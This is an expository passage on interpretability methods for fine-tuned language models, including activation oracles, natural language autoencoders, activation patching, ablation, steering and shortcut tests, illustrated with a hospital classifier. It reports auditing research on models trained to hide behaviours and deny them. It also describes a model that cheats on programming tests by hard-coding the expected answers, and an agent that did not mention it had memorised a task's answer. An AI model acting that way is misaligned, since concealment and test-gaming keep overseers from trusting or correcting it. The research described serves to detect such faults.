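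h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h has length 5 and v is (6, 8), which has length 10, the program adds (3, 4). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, as well as differences between two models' activations. But it discards the size of the difference, so a trivial change is added at the same strength as a large one, and the user should check the size separately.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, classified texts, and used a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it. Training took 10 hours on one data-centre graphics card for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on a newer card for Llama-3.3-70B. It included no fine-tuned models, yet the oracles could extract some of what fine-tuning had added. On models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the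 word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat, it did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves were right over 80% of the time when asked such questions directly. Direct questions are therefore worth trying first, unless there is reason to think that the model hides the answer. The oracles were also not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer when they have little evidence.

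A leading question can make this worse. An oracle asked "Does this model ignore small tumours?" can use the wording of the question to produce a plausible yes. Anthropic researchers who trained similar oracles found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction.

### Natural language autoencoders

The same team, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. It has two modules, both based on the model under study:

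- The activation verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a text.
- The activation reconstructor takes only that text and produces an activation ĥ.

The training loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², with all activations scaled to length 1. If h is (1, 0) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4.

Some early runs that started from plain copies of the model produced garbled text, so the team first trained both modules on Claude's summaries of the source texts. After this stage, the modules explained 30–40% of the variance. Next, the verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from the earlier style. The reconstructor trains on the same texts. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

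An NLA helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Long before the answer began, its texts kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. A hospital group that fine-tunes on translated records could easily make the same mistake.

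In an auditing test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model. Training on invented documents had taught the model about 52 supposed reward-model biases, and further training had taught it to act on 47 of them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that the agent found. By contrast, the introspection adapter found many behaviours in a Llama replica of this model, but not their cause. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give some reason to use both methods on the same model.

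The auditing result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from NLAs trained on activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but descriptions from NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model didn't. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a text true

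In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the texts from four published NLAs into separate claims and checked each claim against the source. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source or had no support in it. For example, one source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's text gave three other names. The texts were still informative enough that a judge that read only the NLA's text could pick the source's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

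Both results are possible because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its main objection to the method. If a verbaliser writes "the patient is called Smith" for every positive margin and "the patient is called Jones" for every negative one, the reconstructor can learn the code and recover the margin status perfectly, even if no patient has either name.

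Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of secret codes like this. When they paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. But a false statement can help the reconstructor without being a code. An invented name, for example, still carries the information that the source was about somebody's name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness claim by claim, by whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

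Training can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that if several activations fit a text, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of those activations. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A text that rules out the last two halves the possibilities, but the average of the other two is still zero, so the error stays at 2. The verbaliser gains nothing by including this information.

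Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the text. Text that rules out possibilities now reduces the error. In tests on three models, false claims increased less during training than with the ordinary method. The reward still depends on recovering the activation, so a false claim that helps the reconstructor can still be rewarded.

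The two teams disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. The teams used different models and judges, which may explain the difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim also damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this test can't settle whether a particular claim is true. All of this evidence concerns claims about the source text, which anyone can check. A claim about what the model was "planning" could be wrong in the same way, and the error would be much harder to catch.

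### Moving to another model

All these tools are tied to a base model. Introspection adapters and oracles normally work only on fine-tuned versions of the model they started from, and each NLA covers a single layer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how well an NLA works on further-trained versions of its base model. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B worked at least as well on lightly fine-tuned versions as on the original, but it was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had continued pre-training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly of code. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder is the most similar to a medical model made by further pre-training.

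The problem was different on versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to conceal a secret word. The variance that the NLA explained fell by 6–10 percentage points on neutral prompts but by 24–39 points on prompts about the secret-word game. The NLA therefore lost the most accuracy on the subject of the fine-tuning, which is usually what the user wants to know about. As with a borrowed dictionary, measuring the fit on domain text first is worthwhile.

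In the same paper's test on bad-advice models, the average grades out of 5 were 3.55 for the ADL, 3.18 for an activation oracle and 2.67 for the NLA. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. NLAs also take a lot of computation to train and run. The main training stage for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 data-centre graphics cards. Once trained, an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of an average San Francisco pathology report would produce about 235,000 tokens of text.

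### Ordinary domain models

Very little of this evidence comes from models that people fine-tuned for everyday work. The 213 Hugging Face models are the main exception, but the questions about them covered only safety. The Qwen2.5-Coder test measured reconstruction, not whether the descriptions were useful. Karvonen and colleagues caution that each of their models had only a few planted changes, whereas real training changes many things at once.

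A hospital that fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to summarise pathology reports could try the introspection adapter published by Shenoy and colleagues. It should first attach the adapter to the unmodified Llama and to a few copies fine-tuned on harmless text. If the adapter produces a description of the same habit as often for those models as for the summariser, the description isn't evidence about the summariser. If, for example, it produces a description of leaving out benign margins only for the summariser, the hospital can compare 50 summaries with the original reports and count the omissions.

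This kind of adapter can't be used for the margin classifier, which writes no text. A separate model could in principle learn to describe the classifier's activations, but the published oracles and NLAs are for text-generating models, so the hospital would have to train one itself.

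## Checking causes by changing activations

A probe may find the hospital's identity in an activation, and a feature may be convincingly named "numbered heading", but neither shows that the margin classifier used that information. You can test this hypothesis by changing the activation while the model runs, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The methods below do this inside the model, much as deleting words does for the input text.

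### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another:

1. Choose two texts that differ only in the point of interest. Here the original report has "margin status for tumor: negative" and the altered one has "positive".
2. Run the altered report and store the output of one component, such as an attention head, at one token position.
3. Run the original report, but replace that component's output with the stored one and let the model finish.
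4. Measure how far the result has moved towards the altered run's result.

A good measure is the gap between the logits for the right and wrong labels, in this case "negative" minus "positive". Suppose the gap is 4 on the original report and −2 on the altered one. With the one component's value swapped in from the altered run, it is −0.5. Then

effect = (4 − (−0.5)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

so this component carries 75% of the effect of changing the word. Counting changed labels would be cruder. The label flips here, which looks like 100%, while a component that moved the gap from 4 to 0.5 would carry 58% of the effect and leave the label as it was.

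The percentages for different components needn't add up to 100. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which one component affects the output only through the next. Patching either one moves the output by the full amount, so adding their scores counts the same effect twice. Asiaee therefore uses individual scores only to rank components, then patches the highest-scoring ones together and measures their combined effect.

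A score above 100% is a reason to check the code, but a valid patch can also exceed 100% if the altered text changes another component that has the opposite effect on the output. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating such scores, which it reports for one of its models, as proof of an invalid patch.

The contrasting text determines what the patch tests. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of objects in lettered boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and asked what one box contained. They wrote separate altered prompts to test for the object, the box's letter and the object's place in the list. Two groups of attention heads mainly passed along the place in the list. A single prompt that changed all three at once couldn't have shown which one the heads passed along.

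**The position** to patch is easy to choose when both texts have the same number of tokens. If the altered report uses the other hospital's template, the tokens no longer line up, but both reports still begin with the classification token. Patching that token's whole vector after the last layer would be uninformative, because the classifier uses only that vector and the score would always be 100%. Patching single heads or earlier layers is more informative.

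**The control** should test whether both the content and the location of the swapped value matter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests content with a source prompt that follows the same rule with different random tokens, and location with an equal number of random heads from outside the suspected group. For margin status, the content control could take the replacement from another patient's report that also says "negative". If this moves the gap as much as the "positive" report did, the patch is only disturbing the model.

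A classifier of BERT's size has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, so testing each one on 100 pairs of reports takes 15,600 runs. As with dictionary features, the highest-scoring components need to be confirmed on pairs that weren't used to find them.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation needs no second text, but it does need a value to replace the component's output. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives zero and the component's average output as the two standard choices. Suppose a component outputs 9 on reports with negative margins and 11 on reports with positive ones. Later layers have never received a zero from it, so a zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to margins. Using the average removes the difference between the labels and keeps the output near its usual level. But when 74% of reports are negative, the average is 9.52, which is still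 closer to the output for negative reports. Averaging over equal numbers of each label gives 10.

Ablating almost any part of a model does some harm, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of random removals. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested a LoRA-tuned Qwen3-8B on following chains of linked lines. Removing ten attention heads that attend to the previous link cut accuracy on 12-line prompts from 87% to 46%. Removing ten random heads from the same layers cut it to 79%, so about 8 of the 41 points lost could be general damage.

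With a LoRA adapter, one can remove only what fine-tuning added. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this by setting the matrix B to zero in a range of layers, which leaves the base weights in those layers working. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a search-ranking model both by omitting the adapter from some layers and by keeping it only in those layers. Keeping it only in a window within layers 10–18 gave more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. In some groups of layers, keeping the adapter helped but omitting it hardly hurt, which suggests that other layers had learned to do the same work.

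Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The direction might be a feature from a dictionary, or the average activation on positive reports minus the average on negative ones. The user also chooses the layer, the token positions and the strength α. Several strengths, both signs, and random directions of the same length are worth trying.

Replacing the component along one direction, as in the test on activation differences, can also check the probe that identified a report's hospital 98% of the time. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the average of h · u over equal numbers of reports from each hospital, then

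h′ = h + (c − h · u)u

sets every report to the same value along u. If the margin predictions change much more than they do for random directions, the classifier was using something along u. If they stay the same, someone should train a new probe on the edited activations, because the hospital's identity may also lie along other directions.

### What interventions show about fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers that count letters. In one test, they took a model that had mainly learned to count the letter "a" and fine-tuned it to count "b". When the fine-tuning strings always had one more "b" than "a", the model could keep counting "a" and add one. Removing 5–15 neurons brought back the old skill and damaged the new one. They call the small added part a "wrapper". It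 formed most clearly when the learning rate was low and the base model had little practice with "b".

They also fine-tuned story-writing models to avoid plot twists, then trained them briefly on stories with twists. In one version, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. A model that had never learned twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. So fine-tuning had hidden much of the ability without deleting it.

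Prakash and colleagues looked for something similar in full-sized models. In Llama-7B, they found 72 attention heads that could do the box task when they fixed every other head at its average output. They then repeated the test with the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
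| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads scored 0.01 or less, well below the 0.14 expected from guessing, so keeping random heads broke the models. This makes them a weak control, because most sets of heads that leave a working model would score higher.

Their next test is more convincing. They ran Goat and Llama on the same prompt and copied activations from Goat into Llama. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama's accuracy to Goat's. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism Llama already had, although the circuits they found in the arithmetic models were larger, with 175 heads. The description of the fetching heads may also be too simple, because Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls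 in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that several of these heads don't consistently behave as described.

Llama could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly. Fine-tuning left the components in the circuits mostly the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The researchers kept only the top 5% of connections, ranked by a gradient-based estimate, so some of this change may come from connections that moved slightly above or below the cut-off. Still, it makes sense that a model needs more rewiring to learn a task than to improve at one it can already do.

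Asiaee used the same kind of copying between models on Pythia-410M, fine-tuned separately for school mathematics, general knowledge and biomedical questions. On the last two, copying five components into the base model recovered over 90% of the improvement in the probability of the reference answer. The fine-tuned model's accuracy may not carry over as well. Finding these components also doesn't show where to train. When Asiaee compared small LoRA adapters of equal size, their performance depended on more than their placement.

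The effect of changing activations also seems to depend on what fine-tuning taught the model. As a text-generating model processes a prompt, it stores vectors for each token, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped these vectors between base and fine-tuned models on 12 tasks. Given the fine-tuned model's vectors, the base model usually adopted habits such as answering in German or refusing everything, but it generally didn't acquire skills such as extracting records into a structured format. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's vectors removed most of the habits but left most of the skills.

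Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the fixed tokens of the chat template, which were the same in every training example. A hospital's summariser could likewise pick up its house style at these template tokens and extract Gleason grades while writing the summary. The pattern may not hold for every training method, because the models relied less on the stored vectors after full fine-tuning or LoRA at higher learning rates. *Representational Inertia* (2026) instead swapped activations at a chosen layer, and also found that base-model activations can reverse fine-tuned behaviour.

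There is less evidence from medical text. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model used largely the same components for jargon. On one of its two tasks, removing the top-ranked components hurt performance only slightly more than removing random ones, so that ability was probably spread across too many components for a short list to describe.

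### A medical model that changes its answer

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays and sometimes change their answer when someone rewords the question. For the same image, MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, answered yes to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" and no to "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?"

They collected 158 such flips and compared the two wordings using a sparse autoencoder at layer 17. Feature 3818 was among those that changed most. It scored 312 on "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 on "Big heart?", and they interpret it as a response to formal wording that makes the model more cautious. To test this, they returned the one feature to its value under the original wording:

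x_patched = x_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) × d

where f is the feature's score and d its direction. On average this recovered 45% of the change in the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. The answer went back to the original in 23 of the 158 cases, and in 43 cases the patch recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

As a control, they patched 158 questions whose answers hadn't flipped, and the gap moved by only 0.03. But the patch subtracts the feature's change, which was probably small in those cases, so little was likely to happen. They had a better control when they set the feature to zero for every question:

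| Change | Questions with a flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Unrelated feature of similar strength set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question rewritten in a fixed form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and question rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% |

The feature clearly has an effect. The model doesn't seem to have become more consistent by ignoring the image, since swapping in another patient's X-ray changed the answer slightly more often than before (32.4% of the time, up from 30.8%). For a hospital, though, rewriting the question (fourth row) may be the most useful method. It achieved two-thirds of the reduction with less than half the loss in accuracy, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

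*PSF-Med* says that MedGemma and the autoencoder are both based on Gemma 2, but its settings list the autoencoder as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it`. According to its model page, Google trained that autoencoder on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) confirms that MedGemma is also built on Gemma 3, so the autoencoder comes from the right model family but was trained on the general model rather than the medical one. This can matter because fine-tuning changes how features score. In Chopra's tests on Gemma 3 1B, the similarity between scores before and after fine-tuning fell to 0.557 in one late layer.

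This is more of a problem for the feature's name than for the patching result, since subtracting a direction and measuring the effect is a fair test wherever the direction came from. One published example also counts against the name, because the model answers no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" Sadanandan and Behzadan also compare "feature 3818" across seven layers to show that layer 17 matters most. If they used a separate dictionary for each layer, as Google provides, the number refers to an unrelated feature in each.

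Some of the flips may also be legitimate. The test in the table used 4,407 questions from one hospital's X-rays, but only 3,266 from that source remain in the final benchmark, after a language model screened out rewordings that changed the meaning. Repeating the test on the remaining questions would show whether they are.

### LM-Debugger and the limits of steering

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is an early interface for making such edits by hand. It works on GPT-2, where each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by a multiplier, to the residual stream. For a given prompt, the interface lists the ten strongest vectors in each layer and translates them into words. The user can also search all the vectors for a word. To switch a vector off, the user sets its multiplier to zero. Switching it on gives it the same multiplier as the strongest vector in the layer.

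For the prompt "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for words related to software, found two suitable vectors and switched them on. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

The edit works, but it doesn't show why GPT-2 predicted "nurse", because the two software vectors may have had no part in the original answer. To investigate the cause, a user could switch off the vectors that promote "nurse", or patch in activations from "My husband is working as a", and see which of these changes alter the prediction. The same caution applies to the margin classifier, because a strong enough push towards "positive" will change its label on almost any report, whether or not the classifier normally uses that direction.

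### Backup components and unnatural activations

A component can matter and still pass an ablation test with no visible effect, because others do the same job. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed four attention heads from a small model, separately and together:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Head 3 | 0.83 |
| Head 6 | 0.81 |
| Head 14 | 0.77 |
| Head 15 | 0.60 |
| All four | 0.15 |
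| Four others from the same layer | 0.85 |

The losses from removing the four heads separately add up to 0.37, but removing them together causes a loss of 0.69. Someone who tested only head 3 would have dismissed it. The figures don't show whether the heads always share the work or whether some take over only when another is missing. Removing heads in groups addresses either case, but a BERT-sized model has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, so the user needs a reason to group particular heads, such as similar attention patterns.

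Edits can also push a model into states that no real text would produce. In one test, Loos and Eberle replaced all the stored vectors of models fine-tuned to turn sentences into structured commands, and between 17% and 41% of the answers became repetitive loops. Counting those answers as evidence of a lost skill would have exaggerated how much the skill depended on the stored vectors.

The problem is harder to see in a classifier, because it outputs a label whatever happens inside it. One check is to compare the size of the edited activations with their normal range on real reports. Another is to test whether the edit also disturbs a task it shouldn't affect. If the hospital has trained one model to predict both margin status and Gleason grade, an edit aimed at margins should not change the predicted grades.

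## Testing the tools against known answers and with users

The checks so far test one finding at a time, so they don't show how often a tool is right. Measuring that requires a list of correct answers, which nobody has for most models. One solution is to train a copy of the model to have a known fault, then check whether the tool finds it.

### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods against known answers. In one example, four methods scored the same film review. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to names couldn't have used these scores to find out.

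Their test has five steps:

1. Invent marker tokens that don't occur in the data, and a rule that links them to the labels. In the simplest rule, one marker means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder rule, the marker counts only if a second token is also present. In another, the order of two markers decides the label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the markers at random positions and set the labels by the rule, whatever the text says. Add one of these for every five real texts.
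3. Train one model on the mixture and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts in which the markers decide the label.
5. Run each attribution method on the first model and count how many of its top-scoring tokens are markers.

Step 4 checks that the model uses the markers. The BERT models trained on mixtures got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. So nothing in these texts except the markers could have given the answer.

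The score is precision, the share of the top k tokens that are markers, where k is the number of tokens in the rule. A method that always finds one of two markers and never the other scores 0.5. The table shows precision averaged over three datasets and three rules. LSTM is the older, recurrent type of network.

| Method | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
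| Gradient, average | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, blank-token baseline | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients, but one takes their length and the other their average. A gradient of (3, −4) has a length of 5 but an average of −0.5, because the positive and negative parts partly cancel. Bastings and colleagues think a similar choice explains why another team found planted words only 12–13% of the time. The zero baseline, which the inventors of integrated gradients recommend for text, did badly on BERT, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference.

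These results favour the gradient's length for a BERT-type margin classifier, with some reservations. The length has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against a label. The lowest score, 0.87, came from IMDb reviews, which are about ten times as long as the texts in the shortest dataset, and pathology reports may be longer still. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. The gradient's length ranked first on BERT but only fifth on the LSTM, so it is worth repeating the test on any new type of model.

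A hospital could repeat this test in an afternoon, since fine-tuning the classifier takes about three hours. The marker could be an invented code in the report header. A second copy of the classifier could be trained with a marker closer to a real template, such as a numbered heading that agrees with the label 80% of the time. The model will then use both the heading and the findings, so there is no single correct top word. The hospital can instead swap the heading, measure how far the logit moves, and check whether the tool gives the heading high scores in the reports where the logit moves most.

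### Random weights and scrambled evidence

The opposite test is to give a tool a model with nothing to find. Earlier sections used random weights as a baseline for probes and as a check on highlights and feature names. The same procedure works for any tool that returns a score:

1. Make 19 copies of the model with different random weights.
2. Run the tool on the real model and on all 19 copies, with the same texts and settings.
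3. See where the real model ranks.

If the tool responds only to the text and the architecture, the real model has a one in 20 chance of ranking first. If the tool produces highlights or names, a tester can mix the outputs and ask a colleague to pick out the real model's.

A random model is a weak control because it has learned nothing about language. A stronger control for the margin classifier is a copy fine-tuned on the same reports with the labels shuffled. That copy keeps what BERT learned in pretraining and has processed pathology text, but it could not learn what margin status means from shuffled labels. If the tool highlights *tumor* and *margin* just as strongly in the copy, those highlights aren't evidence about the real classifier. Tools that write sentences need the unmodified base model as their control, because a random network's activations are unlike anything the tools were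 trained on.

An AI agent that interprets the results needs a control too. Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results they gave their agent, in steps from half noise to all noise. The agent's accuracy hardly fell until the results were more than 70% noise. Either the agent could still make out the pattern, or it was partly relying on something other than the results.

### AuditBench

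Markers are suitable for testing word scores, but a text-generating model can have faults that aren't tied to a few words. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools that look for such faults. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

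The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Using every combination of teaching method and concealment training for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

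An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
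| The model's guesses at what a user would say, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools don't need access to the model's internals. The 58.0% is close to the 59% that the introspection adapter reached on these models in a separate study.

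Five tools used the models' internals: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. None of the five compares a model with its base model, so these results don't cover the Activation Difference Lens or crosscoders.

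In one case, the sparse autoencoder helped the agent identify that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and 14 with activation oracles. However, the model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop the tools, so the test probably favours both.

### Why informative tools didn't help

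Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools by checking whether the outputs contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on that measure but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often failed to make use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, it never called the tool. When it could force the opening of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper models were useful because they tried many varied prompts without the agent having to come up with them.

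Some tools distracted the agents. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these up. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 out of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone.

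The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder returned features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

A person could make any of these mistakes. Someone who reads that "numbered heading" is a strong feature of the margin classifier still has to think of the template, then the second hospital, then the layout swap. So it's worth testing the tool with the people who will use it.

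In a different auditing task, however, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an agent was helped by a tool that uses the internals, natural language autoencoders, which return sentences instead of lists of features. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also benefit more from the tools in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the advantage of helper models may shrink as agents improve.

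### When the answer key is wrong or already known

Another way to test an agent is to see whether it can reproduce a published finding. Haklay and colleagues tried this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components that earlier researchers had linked to six tasks. The agent had to work out what each component did, using attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. It ran about 14 experiments per component. A judge model compared its descriptions with the published ones, and the agent seemed to do fairly well.

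The agent that ran its own experiments did about as well as a model that received one fixed set of results and ran none. A score based only on the final answer gives no credit for careful work, and the published answers used for scoring weren't always right. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

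Claude, the model behind the agent, had also memorised the answer to at least one task, which was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked directly, it listed the attention heads involved and their roles from memory. Nobody would have noticed without asking, because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and its answers weren't perfect. For other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism without any experiments.

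AuditBench could develop the same problem, because its 14 behaviours are public and future agents may have read about them. A hospital can avoid it by choosing its marker at random and keeping it secret from whoever runs the tool.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The size of the change therefore serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

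silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6, which means the head fits its group well. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, the average score was 0.21 for the experts' groups, 0.03 for the agent's and −0.28 for random ones. The measure can show that heads belong together, but not that the group's description is correct.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

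The AuditBench results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder concealment, and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on the second group, so someone who had tested only the first group would have recommended tools that don't work on the second.

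Ordinary fine-tuning differs from both because it changes many things at once and doesn't train the model on 40,000 documents written about the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults develop more diffusely. The evidence on activation differences fits this warning, since the trace of a narrow subject faded as researchers mixed other text into the training data.

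The faults planted in the AuditBench models are in one respect harder to find than accidental ones, because the models were trained to hide them. A hospital's summariser that leaves out benign margins has had no such training, so comparing its summaries with the original reports should reveal the omissions without any special tool.

Bastings and colleagues' markers are artificial in a different way, because each rule always gave the right label and its markers didn't occur in normal text. A method that misses such an obvious shortcut probably won't find a subtle one, but one that finds it may still miss a template spread over forty tokens and only weakly linked to the label.

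The most realistic test models are ones that went wrong by accident. When a team discovers a mislabelled column or a leaked header, it can keep the faulty model when it trains a new one. After a few years, it might have five or ten models with known, unplanned faults. That is too few for precise percentages, but enough to show that a tool misses the kinds of fault the team tends to make.

### Whether explanations help people

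A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. Participants first studied some of the model's predictions and guessed its output on new examples. They then saw explanations for the examples they had studied, and guessed again. In a second test, they guessed the model's output on an altered input, with and without an explanation of its original prediction. Participants never saw explanations of the outputs they had to guess, because those explanations could give the answer away.

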